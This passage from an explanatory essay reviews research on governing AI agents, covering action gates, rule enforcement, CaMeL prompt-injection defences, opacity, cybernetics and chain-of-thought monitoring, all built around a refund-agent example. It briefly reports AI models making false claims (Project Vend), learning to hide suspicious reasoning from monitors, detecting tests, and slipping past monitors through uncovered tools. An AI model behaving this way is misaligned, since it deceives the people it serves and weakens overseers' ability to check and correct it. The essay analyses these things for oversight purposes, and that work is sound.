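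McCann reports 454 machine-checked theorems for his version of this design. They concern the architecture, so they would hold even if a shop's policy was to refund nobody, and he says the system would faithfully enforce a bad policy. The design's checks seem to add little delay. On his own system, the median operation over 50 runs took 0.23 milliseconds with them and 0.24 without.

He also argues that monitoring by a separate system is inadequate because small gaps add up. If a monitor covers 99% of the paths to an effect, the chance that at least one of n independent actions escapes it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% after 100 actions and 99.996% after 1,000. The arithmetic is right, but the assumption of independence is doubtful. A gap is usually a particular tool that the monitor doesn't cover, such as the vouchers, so whether an agent escapes through it depends on whether the agent uses that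 tool. An agent that has learned to prefer vouchers will escape the monitor every day.

### Does Rice's theorem rule out governing behaviour?

McCann makes the stronger claim that no method based on judging a program's behaviour can close the gap, even in principle. He relies on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, which concerns properties of what programs do rather than how they are written. Rice proved that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

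No perfect checker can exist that reads any program and tells whether it would ever pay out more than the refund limit of 500 euros. If one existed, it could also be used to tell whether any program P that makes no payments eventually finishes or runs for ever. We could write a new program that first runs P and then pays 600 euros, which would break the limit if and only if P finishes. But Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can tell in general whether a program finishes.

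Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) used the same construction in the journal article *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, with harm to humans in place of the 600 euros. They assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that nobody could compute in advance whether such a machine would do harm, and that a containment procedure that depends on this computation is impossible.

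Both arguments rule out a checker that reads an arbitrary program beforehand and always predicts correctly what it will do. A gate doesn't have to predict anything. If the new program finishes running P and submits a 600-euro payment, the gate blocks it because it exceeds the 500-euro limit. If P never finishes, the program never submits the payment. Neither theorem prevents an outside authority from checking each step as it happens, so neither shows that AI systems are ungovernable.

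McCann agrees about gates, and his own design relies on the properties of a structured request being easy to decide. He is less convincing when he uses Rice's theorem against content filters, which block unacceptable outputs. He concedes that filters avoid Rice's problem by judging one output at a time, but says they fail anyway because nobody can formally specify "harmful" or "private" for ordinary language. That seems a good objection, but it is about the vagueness of words and doesn't depend on Rice's theorem.

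Designers can get around the theorem in two other ways. They can build a checker that rejects every program it cannot prove compliant, which lets no bad program through but also rejects some good ones. Or they can restrict the programming language until the question becomes decidable. McCann acknowledges this second option but points out that the number of cases may still be unmanageable. He estimates it to be on the order of M^(NK) for N tools with M settings each over K steps. With 3 tools, 10 settings and 5 steps, that is already 10¹⁵.

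The theorem does limit a gate when a request contains a program. Many agents have a tool that runs code they write. "Run this script" is a structured request, and the gate can check whether the agent has permission to run scripts, but it cannot determine in general what the script will do. The check then has to happen where the script's effects leave the machine.

### Rules that come early enough

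Checking each step can also fail because the step that breaks the rule may come too late to prevent. "Never hit a wall" is a safety property because a collision happens at a definite moment, but by then refusing a command can no longer prevent it. A car travelling at 100 km/h and braking at 8 m/s² needs about 48 metres to stop. The enforceable rule is therefore to brake once a wall is within that distance, recalculated as the speed changes, and somebody has to work out this rule in advance.

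*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a preprint, proposes a way to enforce rules of this kind. The AI system runs on one device, and the car's steering, motor and brakes are connected to another. A deterministic program between them, the rule enforcement module, compares each command with the state of the car and the current rules. It passes on compliant commands. When a command is forbidden, it either substitutes a permitted one, for example by reducing the steering angle to the maximum for the current speed, or does nothing.

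The paper starts from the worst case, an AI with unlimited intelligence whose goal is to cause a catastrophe. Traffic specialists, not programmers, would write the rules in near-natural language. The module loads only rules with a valid digital signature, and the design can require several officials to sign.

The guarantee depends on three assumptions:

- The AI and the system it controls run on physically separate devices.
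- The AI can attack only through software and networks, not by physically altering the hardware.
- Humans can write rules that, if fully enforced, prevent the foreseeable dangers.

The formal proof shows that, if the cryptography holds, the module and the rules that run are the ones people signed. It also concludes that every command reaching the car is acceptable, but this depends mostly on the assumption that there is a rule which makes every command acceptable. Wang and colleagues say openly that they assume the rules are complete, because their aim is to stop an AI from getting around rules, whatever the rules are.

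Writing the rules may be harder than they suggest. They give "slow down or brake when encountering obstacles" as an example of a clear rule. A person can follow it easily, but the module needs input that identifies obstacles, and recognising them in a camera image usually takes another learned model. If that model classifies a child as a shadow, the module will correctly apply the rule to a false description of the road. Refusing to act can also cause harm. A system can safely withhold a doubtful refund, but a car that does nothing at a sharp bend may leave the road.

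The prototype's test was much simpler than driving. GPT-4o-mini, a small, older language model, had to find a path across a square grid of passable and impassable cells. Wang and colleagues generated ten random maps of each size and ran the test ten times on each map.

| Map size | Model alone | Model with rule enforcement module |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 90% | 100% |
| 5 × 5 | 70% | 100% |
| 7 × 7 | 10% | 100% |

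When the model tried to leave the road, the module reported the violation and prompted it to plan again until the next step was compliant. So the improvement from 10% to 100% comes from feedback and repeated attempts as well as from the gate. The task also suits the method unusually well, since the map is known exactly and one rule covers every possible mistake. In separate tests, the prototype refused to load an altered module or rule file. The results show that the parts work together, but they provide little evidence about how the method would perform in traffic.

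### Governing what a system will be able to do

An agent can extend its future powers without any immediate effect. *AI Space Physics* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026), a preprint that offers a set of definitions rather than an empirical theory, describes an agent that installs a payment connector and obtains a credential but does not use either yet. A gate that checks only payments would miss both steps. Romanchuk and Bondar call this a second-order effect and want the gate to approve or refuse it as it would a payment. They treat policy changes that widen an agent's permissions the same way, so if the shop raised the refund limit from 50 to 500 euros, that decision would need its own approval and record.

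To meet their criterion of strong governability, a system of agents must satisfy several conditions. Every effect, including second-order ones, must pass through a gate that cannot be bypassed. The gate's decision, a permanent record of it and the effect itself must happen as one indivisible step. Anyone with the record, the policy version and a description of the context must be able to work out afterwards whether the gate allowed, rejected or quarantined the action.

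The requirement for an indivisible step is meant to exclude systems that act first and log later, because a crash between the two would leave a payment without a record. The requirement is hard to meet literally because the shop controls its own records but not the payment company's computers. The shop can write the record first, but then a crash may leave a record of a payment that never went out. That error is the better one to risk because an accountant can find and correct it fairly easily.

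Romanchuk and Bondar also give a counting argument for governing a system's effects instead of inferring its internal state. An observer who receives one bit of information per step can distinguish at most 2ᵗ histories after t steps. If the number of possible internal states grows as 2²ᵗ, then after ten steps the observer can distinguish at most 1,024 histories while the system has about a million possible states, so many states must look the same from outside. As they acknowledge, the conclusion holds only if the number of internal states grows that fast. It also applies only to an outside observer, not to a provider that can record what happens within the model.

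Approvals take time, and the paper models this as a queue. If Aₜ items arrive for review in period t and the reviewers can handle R, the backlog B develops as

Bₜ₊₁ = max(0, Bₜ + Aₜ − R).

If the shop's agents generate 12 items a day and its only reviewer handles 10, then after 50 working days 100 items are waiting, and the newest will wait ten days for a decision. A gate that needs human judgement can therefore be impossible to bypass and still be useless, because either decisions will take too long or the reviewer will start approving items without reading them.

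The criterion depends on a complete list of the channels through which the system can affect the world, and one missing channel invalidates the claim that the system meets it. The criterion is a definition, and nobody has yet reported how many real deployments would satisfy it. Romanchuk and Bondar write that "strong governability does not imply safety". It only gives people something definite to test safety claims against.

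Whether it is plausible to list every route through which an agent can act depends on its tools. For a shop's agent with a payment tool and a voucher tool, the list is short. It can also be short for an agent with a web browser, since everything goes out as a web request and one gate can inspect every request. But the same kind of request might submit a comment, order a sofa or cancel an insurance policy, and the gate would need information about every website to tell these apart, which makes good rules hard to write. Rules for narrow tools are simple, but somebody has to remember to put a check on every tool.

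### Separating instructions from data

The checks described so far don't restrict what the agent can propose. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, also controls which information can influence which part of a decision. It is designed to defend against prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in data it reads, such as an email.

CaMeL divides the work between two language models, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*. The privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in restricted Python. The quarantined model reads untrusted material but has no tools, and can only return values such as a name or an amount. An interpreter runs the plan, tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and checks a policy before every tool call.

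For the shop, the plan might be to look up the order, extract the reason for the complaint, and, if the reason is damage, refund the price to the card on file. A customer's message can change the extracted reason, and therefore which branch of the plan runs, but it cannot add a step that sends the money to another card. CaMeL would still not catch the customer who lies about the lamp, because the plan handles the lie like any other data.

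Papers differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it as stopping nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, with comparable task performance. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026) found a larger reduction when they applied CaMeL to groups of agents. They tested five models on 112 professional tasks in which an orchestrator delegates work to four specialised agents. Putting CaMeL on each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

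Protecting every agent individually doesn't protect the group, since one agent's output can become another's instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore built a stricter version that also keeps instructions and data apart between agents. It lowered performance by a further 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for the two strongest models. Overall, the loss tended to be smaller for more capable models.

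Much of the difficulty is that the privileged model has to write a plan for data it has not seen. An ordinary agent sees what a database returns and then works out how to read it. Under CaMeL, the model must work this out before the data arrives, so the researchers had to add a full description of each tool's output format to get reasonable results.

The policies also block legitimate work. Nikolaou and colleagues compared CaMeL with their own extension of it, CaMeLoT, by running AgentDojo's 97 user tasks on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, with no attacks present. Both systems completed 42 tasks and blocked 17. In another 22, both systems' plans complied with the rules but did not do what the user wanted.

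CaMeLoT checks the entire plan before any of it runs. CaMeL's policies judge one tool call at a time, so they cannot naturally express a rule such as "every incident ticket must be resolved or escalated before the agent finishes". A halting monitor cannot enforce such a rule, because the agent could always resolve or escalate the ticket later. CaMeLoT converts the plan into a finite diagram of states and examines every path through it, which is possible because the plan is a short program in a restricted language. If a path violates a rule, CaMeLoT describes the path to the planning model, which tries again.

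The researchers wrote seven unsafe plans for an agent that handles security alerts. CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one, but the researchers had deliberately chosen rules that CaMeL can't check. CaMeLoT can also reject safe plans, because it treats any value of doubtful origin as untrusted. It could check 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies before the agent runs. The other six depend on facts available only during the run, such as who can read a shared file. CaMeLoT also checks only that the plan includes a call to resolve the ticket, so an agent that marks a ticket as resolved without investigating anything would pass.

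CaMeL falls between controlling only what a system does and controlling how it decides. It determines what the model can take into account when choosing a plan, but it doesn't change the model's weights or explain why the model chose that plan.

### Harm done by words

McCann limits his argument to actions such as payments and database entries, and leaves what models say to other methods. But a chatbot's reply is also an effect, and the scaffold could hold it back, though it is difficult to write a rule for doing so. When Air Canada's chatbot promised a retroactive discount, a gate could have checked the message's length or whether it contained a card number. To catch the false promise, it would have had to compare the message's meaning with the airline's fare rules.

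A company can use a second model to judge each of its chatbot's replies. This may catch many errors, but people cannot verify the second model in the way Anderson required, and its decisions depend on another set of weights. The company can instead restrict the chatbot to approved sentences. That is easy to verify, but the chatbot would probably be no more useful to customers than a page of frequently asked questions.

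A system's decisions can also bypass a gate through the people it advises. Suppose the refund agent has no payment tool and only advises a clerk, who accepts its advice in 99 cases out of 100. Every tool call the agent makes passes its check, and the payment requests come from an authorised employee, but the agent still determines nearly all of the refunds. A gate on the agent's own actions can't prevent this, so the shop would have to govern the advice or the clerk's habit of accepting it.

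An agent can also do harm by omission. If it rejects every claim from customers who write poor English, it never proposes to pay them, so the gate has no payment to block.

### Responding to human reasons

Philosophers have a more general objection to relying on gates. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven ask what it takes for people to be in control of a machine that acts without them, a question that arose in the debate about autonomous weapons, and propose two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its environment. The tracing condition requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person in its design or operation who understands both the system and their own moral responsibility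 for it.

A gate does not ensure tracking. The shop gives refunds because it wants to compensate people who received damaged goods, and it doesn't want to reward fraud. An agent that approved claims at random would respond to neither reason, yet it could keep every payment under the limit. A gate can even work against the reasons behind it. If a customer paid 80 euros for a lamp that never arrived, a full refund would be right by the shop's own standards, but a 50-euro limit blocks it unless someone has planned for an exception.

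Defenders of gates can argue that the agent and the gate together form one system, and that the limit makes this system respond to one of the shop's reasons, its wish not to lose much money. That is true, and more rules would make the system respond to more of the shop's reasons. But each rule covers only the considerations that its writers foresaw and could express in terms the gate can check. The tracking condition concerns the cases the rules don't cover, where the agent itself has to notice what matters.

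Neither tracking nor alignment makes a system governable. The shop would be pleased with an agent that responded to all of its reasons, but if those reasons changed, or a new version of the model responded to them less well, the shop would need a gate.

For a shop worried only about losing money, a limit with a running total and checks on every voucher may well be enough. A shop that has to answer to a regulator for treating its customers fairly will also have to examine how the agent weighs one claim against another, because an unfair refusal never reaches the payment gate.

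## Does a system have to be understood before it can be governed?

Suppose a regulator asks why the shop's refund agent turned down a particular customer, and the shop answers that nobody knows. The agent is opaque, meaning that people lack usable knowledge about how it decides. How opaque it is always depends on who is trying to understand it. The customer sees only the refusal. The shop can also read the system prompt, the order record and whatever reason the agent gave. The provider has the model's internal calculations as well, though its engineers may not be able to work out from them why the agent refused.

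### Three sources of opacity

In a 2016 paper on machine-learning algorithms, Jenna Burrell traced opacity to three sources, which Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, adapts to questions of governance:

- Secrecy. A company or government knows how its system works but withholds the information.
- Lack of expertise. The information is available, but the observer can't read code or statistics.
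- Mismatch. A learned model combines an enormous number of values in ways that don't correspond to steps of human reasoning, so even an expert with full access can't follow it.

A court can end secrecy by ordering disclosure. Training can address a lack of expertise, as can an independent auditor who reads the material on other people's behalf. Neither remedy resolves the mismatch between how a model calculates and how people reason. Even if the provider gave the regulator all hundred billion of a model's weights, the regulator still wouldn't know why the agent refused the customer. The remaining options are to use a simpler model, test how the system behaves, or develop tools that translate its calculations into terms people can use.

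COMPAS, a statistical model used in sentencing to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, is opaque because its developer treats the method as a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using COMPAS, although the court could not verify the method. It required written warnings about the tool's limitations and barred judges from letting the score determine a sentence. Rost argues that any reviewer with statistical training could assess COMPAS if given access, so ordinary legal reform could remove this kind of opacity.

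Outsiders learned a good deal about COMPAS even without that reform. Rost cites a study that found it only marginally better than untrained volunteers at predicting who would reoffend, and an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica that found Black defendants were nearly twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as high-risk. Both findings come from comparing predictions with what defendants later did, which doesn't require the formula. But a defendant still can't inspect or challenge the calculation behind his score.

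### Does opacity rule out accountability?

Tshilidzi Marwala argues in *Rational Opacity* (United Nations University, 2026) that opacity undermines democratic government because accountability depends on decisions that people can explain and contest. Nobody, including the engineers, can fully explain the decisions of deep learning systems. So when such a system denies someone a loan, a welfare benefit or parole, that person has no meaningful way to appeal.

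The conclusion follows only if an appeal requires an explanation of the original decision, and often it doesn't. A customer can ask a clerk to look at the photograph of the lamp and decide the claim again. The clerk needs the evidence, a rule about damaged goods and the authority to pay, but doesn't need to know anything about the model's weights. Courts also sometimes hear a case afresh instead of reviewing the earlier decision.

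A fresh decision helps less when nobody can check the right answer. A parole board can't look up whether a prisoner will reoffend, so it can only replace the system's prediction with its own. A fresh decision also doesn't settle a complaint about the reason for the original one. If the agent refused a customer because of her spelling, paying her later doesn't show that her spelling was the reason or protect the next customer. An auditor can look for a pattern across many cases, as ProPublica did, but this takes time and data that one customer doesn't have.

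Marwala concedes that human institutions have always been opaque too. But he argues that people can question a flawed human judgement and eventually overturn it, while an algorithm that makes millions of decisions a day is too fast for the usual means of redress. That is a serious problem, but it comes more from the number of decisions than from their opacity. If the agent refuses 2,000 claims a night and 5% of the customers appeal, the shop has 100 appeals to hear. At ten minutes each, they take nearly 17 hours, however well the agent explained its refusals.

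Holding someone responsible requires even less understanding. The tribunal in the Air Canada case made the airline pay for its chatbot's mistake without anyone explaining how the model made it. Opacity therefore seems to hinder some kinds of governance, especially those that depend on reasons, but not all of them.

### How many responses does an overseer need?

Cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and organisms, offers a more exact account of what an overseer needs. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) treats regulation as a game. A disturbance occurs, the regulator responds, and a table that the regulator can't change gives the outcome for each combination of disturbance and response. The regulator succeeds if every outcome falls within an acceptable set. Ashby calls the number of distinguishable possibilities "variety". Under his law of requisite variety, a regulator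 with few responses can reduce the variety of outcomes only so far.

For example, suppose the refund agent overpays by a whole number of euros from 0 to 7. The overseer can either do nothing or deduct 4 euros.

| Overpayment before the response | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Overpayment left | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

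An overseer who has only two possible deductions for eight different overpayments can reduce the number of possible results to four, but no rule for choosing between the deductions can reduce it further. At least four of the overpayments must get the same deduction, and subtracting the same amount from four different overpayments leaves four different results. With eight possible deductions, the overseer could bring the overpayment to zero every time.

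Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the general formula as

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

where V(E), V(D) and V(R) are the varieties of the outcomes, disturbances and responses, and K is any reduction that happens without the regulator, known as buffering. With variety measured in bits, eight situations count as 3 bits and two responses as 1 bit. If K is zero, at least 2 bits remain, which is four outcomes. If the shop's accounts treated 0 and 1 euros as the same amount, 2 and 3 as the same, and so on, K would be 1 bit and two outcomes would remain.

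An overseer needs enough information to choose among its possible responses, as well as enough responses. Ashby therefore states the law in terms of communication, saying that a regulator can't remove more variety than it can carry as a channel. In one of his exercises, a ship's bridge can signal one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and set one of fifty rudder positions every second. The crew can therefore fully counter disturbances from gusts, traffic and shoals only up to roughly 6.3 bits per second. A clerk who approves or rejects one refund a minute supplies at most one bit a minute. Ashby applied the same reasoning to dictators and concluded that Hitler's power to regulate Germany, commonly called total, was that of one man, though he added that this still had to be tested.

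The law doesn't require the overseer to understand why the agent overpays. In the example, she needs to know only the amount. If the shop tolerates overpayments of up to 3 euros, she needs only two deductions instead of eight, since two keep every outcome within that range. An off switch may be enough for an authority that only wants to avoid a disaster, but treating each customer correctly takes many more responses and much more information. Psych Safety's *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a summary of Ashby's book, notes that he also covers very large systems, which people have to regulate even though nobody can fully specify or know them.

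### Must a good regulator be a model?

A later theorem appears to make understanding compulsory. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, of that system, to give the title its last words, measure a regulator's success by the entropy of the outcomes Z:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same and rises as outcomes become more varied. The theorem states that, of the regulators that make entropy as low as possible, the simplest gives one fixed response to each event in the system. "Model" here means only this assignment of responses to events.

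The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes gives one response to an event and sometimes another, and the two lead to different outcomes. It could then give the response that leads to the likelier outcome a little more often. That would make the outcome probabilities more uneven and lower the entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. All the responses it gives to an event must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one without doing any worse.

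The rule "deduct 4 euros from overpayments of 4 or more" is a model in this sense. The overseer could follow it without knowing that the agent contains a neural network. If switching the system off were the best response to every event, that response would also count as a model, although it would contain no information about the system.

Low entropy also differs from what most people would call success, since an overseer who made the agent overpay every customer by exactly 3 euros would achieve zero entropy. And the theorem covers only the simplest optimal regulator, while most authorities would be content with less than the optimum. Conant and Ashby say that other regulators may do equally well without being models, though these are unnecessarily complex. They also acknowledge that "model" has so many definitions that one could seemingly make almost any claim true by choosing among them,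 but they defend their own as picking out a case worth stating.

Conant and Ashby's distinction between error-controlled and cause-controlled regulation is more useful for AI. Error control always leaves some variation because the regulator responds only after an error has occurred. For example, a centre in a cow's brain makes the body produce more heat once the blood has cooled. The cow also has cause control, which can in principle be perfect, because its skin detects cold air and the body can respond before its temperature falls.

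A shop that switches off its agent after a run of wrongful refunds is using error control. To intervene before the first wrongful refund, the shop needs a warning, which it could get from understanding how the agent decides. Understanding is therefore most useful where even the first error would be unacceptable.

### Testing and recall

People have long used error control on things they don't fully understand. Doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades, though researchers still debate how it works. Trials show what it usually does and at what dose it becomes dangerous, and a regulator can withdraw a bad batch without knowing exactly how the drug works.

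The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) governs medical AI in much the same way. By early 2025, according to Rost, it had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI or machine learning, about three quarters of them in radiology. Manufacturers have to provide evidence that a device is safe and effective. The FDA can also approve a plan that sets out in advance which software changes the manufacturer may make and which would need a new review. After a device goes on sale, the FDA collects reports of harm and can change the label, withdraw its authorisation or order a recall, which doesn't require anyone to explain why the software missed a particular tumour.

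The FDA's record is weaker evidence about very opaque systems. Rost notes that most authorised AI devices use fixed algorithms whose logic reviewers can examine, and that the agency had authorised none based on generative AI. Once a device is on sale, the agency relies heavily on manufacturers to report problems. It had lost about 15% of its staff while applications were increasing, and some recalls suggest that the initial review had missed faults.

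Testing can miss rare failures. Suppose the shop runs 1,000 realistic test claims and finds no wrongful refund. If the true rate of wrongful refunds were 0.3%, a clean result would still happen about 5% of the time, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. So the shop can't confidently rule out a rate of 0.3%, which would mean 30 wrongful refunds on a night with ten thousand claims. Even this assumes that customers' claims resemble the test claims and that the system behaves the same way in testing as in use.

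Thirty wrongful refunds of 40 euros each cost 1,200 euros, and the shop can accept that loss, switch off the agent and correct it. The same error rate would be unacceptable in a system that controls a chemical plant, because recalling the system after an explosion would be too late. An authority overseeing such a system needs a gate that works whatever the model does, a better understanding of the model, or a different system.

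### Fluent explanations

A system can also explain itself well and still be hard to govern. If the shop asks its agent why it refused a claim, the agent may answer that the photograph shows wear, not damage in transit. As Solozobov warned, the agent may have made up that reason after refusing the claim, and the shop can't tell by reading it.

In an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic let its Claude model run a small shop in the company's office. The model told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*, to sign a contract. Staff could expose these false claims because anyone can check an account or an address. A stated reason for refusing a refund is much harder to check, because no outside record shows what the model considered.

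A simple scoring formula produces less explanation than a language model but is easier to audit. If a bank's formula subtracts 15 points for high debt, an auditor can repeat the calculation and confirm that debt lowered the applicant's score by 15 points. A language model could output the same reason even if debt had no effect on its recommendation.

An explanation also doesn't make an action reversible. An agent might send 40 euros to a fraudster and accurately explain why it believed him, but the money would still be gone. A law that requires only that AI systems give reasons could make matters worse if officials took the reasons as a sign that somebody had checked the decision. The shop would gain more from its warehouse-scan rule, which ordinary code can check, than from an explanation.

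### Six arrangements compared

Rost tries to find out which parts of governance suffer as AI systems become harder to understand. His study is an unreviewed preprint, and he directs an organisation that works on the governance of advanced AI. He rates six existing arrangements on six dimensions taken from political theory:

- Legitimacy. People bound by a decision could reasonably accept the public reasons for it.
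- Accountability. An independent body can obtain information, demand a justification and impose consequences.
- Power to correct. Someone outside can correct, limit or halt the system. (Rost calls this "corrigibility", though not in the usual sense.)
- Non-domination. The people affected can effectively contest decisions.
- Subsidiarity. Authority lies at the lowest level that can exercise it effectively.
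- Resilience. The arrangement can withstand stress and the failure of one of its parts.

The table gives all 36 ratings and lists the arrangements in Rost's order, from those that govern the least capable systems to those that govern the most capable.

| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Accountability | Power to correct | Non-domination | Subsidiarity | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing tools in US states | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
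| FDA rules for AI devices | Adequate | Strong | Strong | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| Nuclear inspections | Adequate | Strong | Strained | Strained | Strong | Adequate |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Adequate | Failing | Strained | Adequate | Strained |
| Laboratories' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | Strained | Failing | Strained | Failing |

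Rost includes the nuclear row, on the International Atomic Energy Agency, only because people often propose the agency as a model for AI. Its inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of uranium without being able to design a bomb. AI has no equivalent check, because a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't prove that it doesn't.

Rost finds that legitimacy and non-domination suffer more consistently than the power to correct. Leaving out the nuclear row, legitimacy and non-domination are each strained or failing in four arrangements out of five, and the power to correct in two. His explanation is that people have to understand a decision, at least roughly, before they can accept its reasons or contest it. A regulator can order a shutdown without understanding the decision at all. This fits the difference between the customer who wants to know why the agent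 refused her and the shop that only wants to limit its losses.

He also argues that the type of opacity changes as systems become more capable. Disclosure can fix the secrecy around COMPAS. It helps less when the FDA has more devices than it can review, or when standards bodies turn words such as "fairness" into technical requirements with little public debate. In his view, disclosure fails altogether when a model detects a test and changes its behaviour, or when the same company writes the safety rules, runs the tests and interprets the results. In that last case, people outside the company may have plenty of information but no authority to act on it.

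The evidence for this is thin. Rost assigned every rating himself, and he says another analyst could reasonably disagree about several of them. For example, he rates the power to correct as "strained" for the laboratories' commitments because the laboratories can correct their own models. He concedes that "failing" would also be defensible, since no outsider can compel them to do so.

The most capable systems in Rost's sample also have the weakest institutions, so their poor ratings may reflect the institutions rather than the systems' capability. The UK institute tests advanced models but can't order a company to change one, because Parliament hasn't given it that power. Voluntary commitments wouldn't give outsiders the power to correct even a simple product. Without the row on voluntary commitments, the number of strained or failing ratings runs 3, 1, 3 and 4 as capability increases, which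 Rost says is too little to establish a pattern.

COMPAS is also evidence against capability as the main explanation, because it barely outperforms untrained volunteers, yet its use already strains legitimacy and non-domination. The comparison better supports the narrower point that the FDA's legal powers, which don't depend on how the software works, give it more control over 1,250 devices than the voluntary commitments give anyone outside the laboratories.

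### A warning before the error

People can use a warning sign without understanding what causes it. In *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Ruddell (2026) looked for an early sign of mistakes inside language models. He defines governability more narrowly than usual, as whether people can detect a model's errors on a given kind of task before the model commits to an answer, and whether they can then correct them. These two criteria produce four categories.

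| | Correction works | Correction doesn't work |
|---|---|---|
| A signal comes before the error | Governable | Monitor only |
| No signal comes before the error | Steer blind | Ungovernable |

In a "monitor only" case, the software can flag errors but not repair them, so a person has to approve or block each action. In a "steer blind" case, corrections work but nobody knows when to apply them. For both "steer blind" and "ungovernable" cases, Ruddell recommends a separate check on any action that matters.

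Ruddell started with six models, but three couldn't follow the test instructions reliably, so he used only the other three in the search for warnings. One task was to take 8, double it, subtract 4 and multiply by the number of steps taken so far. He counts starting with 8 as a step, so his correct answer is 12 × 3 = 36. A misleading prompt then told the models to count reading the problem as a step too, which gives 12 × 4 = 48.

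Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, settled on the answer 48 at token 94 (a token is a word or part of a word). A measure of how its internal state changed from one token to the next had jumped 57 tokens earlier, at token 37. On an ordinary graphics card, that is between one and two seconds of warning, which is enough time for software to hold a payment but hardly enough for a person to review it. Mistral-7B-Instruct settled on 48 at token 10 with no such jump, and Ruddell reports that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gave no warning either. Phi-3 and Mistral both accepted corrections in some formats, so he classifies Phi-3 as governable and Mistral, which could be corrected but without a warning, as "steer blind". He didn't finish the correction tests on Llama.

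The warning depended on how the model chose its next token. In the first test, Phi-3 always chose the most likely token, and Ruddell reports a detection rate of 100%. When he turned on random sampling at a temperature of 0.7 and ran the same task 50 times, the warning appeared in only 17 runs, or 34%. The 100% is also weaker evidence than it seems, because without sampling, repeated runs on the same prompt are identical.

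The experiment may not measure ordinary mistakes. The models reached 48 because they followed an instruction in the prompt that redefined a step. The jump in Phi-3 might reflect a conflict between that instruction and what the model learned in training. If so, it might not appear when a model is wrong about a customer's lamp.

Ruddell also claims that training before release determines the signal and that light retraining can't create it. On another task, the misleading prompt raised the measure 68-fold in Phi-3 but only 1.3-fold in Mistral, and retraining Mistral in two ways left the ratio near 1. But the two models differ in design and training data, and Ruddell acknowledges that he can't separate these causes. Under the normal prompt, the measure was also 2.3 in one of the retrained versions, compared with 111 in the original, so retraining clearly changed something inside the model even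 though the ratio stayed almost the same.

The results may also have little bearing on today's leading systems, because the largest model Ruddell studied had 7 billion weights and all three that he could evaluate for warnings date from 2023 or 2024. He provides the formulas for his measure only on request. He founded a company that sells assessments based on this method, and nobody has independently reviewed the paper.

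In the shop's system, the scaffold can hold a refund request for a second or a week, so a wrong refund can be stopped after the model has settled on its answer. He concludes that a model without an early signal can't be monitored in time to prevent a wrong action, but that would be true only if the action happened at the moment the model settled. Without an early signal from Mistral, it would be harder to tell which refunds need review, but the spending limit would work as before.

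### Reading a model's reasoning

Another possible early sign is the chain of thought, the text that many current models write before they answer. It can contain calculations, plans and doubts. A second program can read it and stop an action before it happens. If the refund agent wrote that a customer's poor spelling made her claim suspicious, the shop would learn something that no payment record could show.

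Korbak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, described chain-of-thought monitoring as a new but fragile opportunity for oversight. On a hard task, a model may need to write down intermediate results to use them later, so a complicated plan is likely to leave traces in the text, though a simple bad decision may not. The opportunity is fragile because training can change how models write. If developers reward only correct final answers, the text may drift away from readable language. If they penalise suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave it out while still acting on it. Future models might also do more of their reasoning without words. Korbak and colleagues therefore asked developers to measure how well people can monitor their models and to consider the results when deciding on training and release.

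In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model. An authority that relies on a model's written reasoning therefore has to recheck the method with each new model. It should also treat signs of misconduct in that reasoning as stronger evidence than their absence. A written plan to cheat a customer is a good reason to block a payment, but finding no such plan is only weak evidence that the payment is honest.

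### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to read a model's internal calculations without relying on what it writes. They have found patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and they can strengthen or weaken these patterns to see what changes. In a demonstration that the *New Yorker* described in February 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic strengthened Claude's pattern for cheese. The model first worked cheese into its answers and eventually described itself as cheese.

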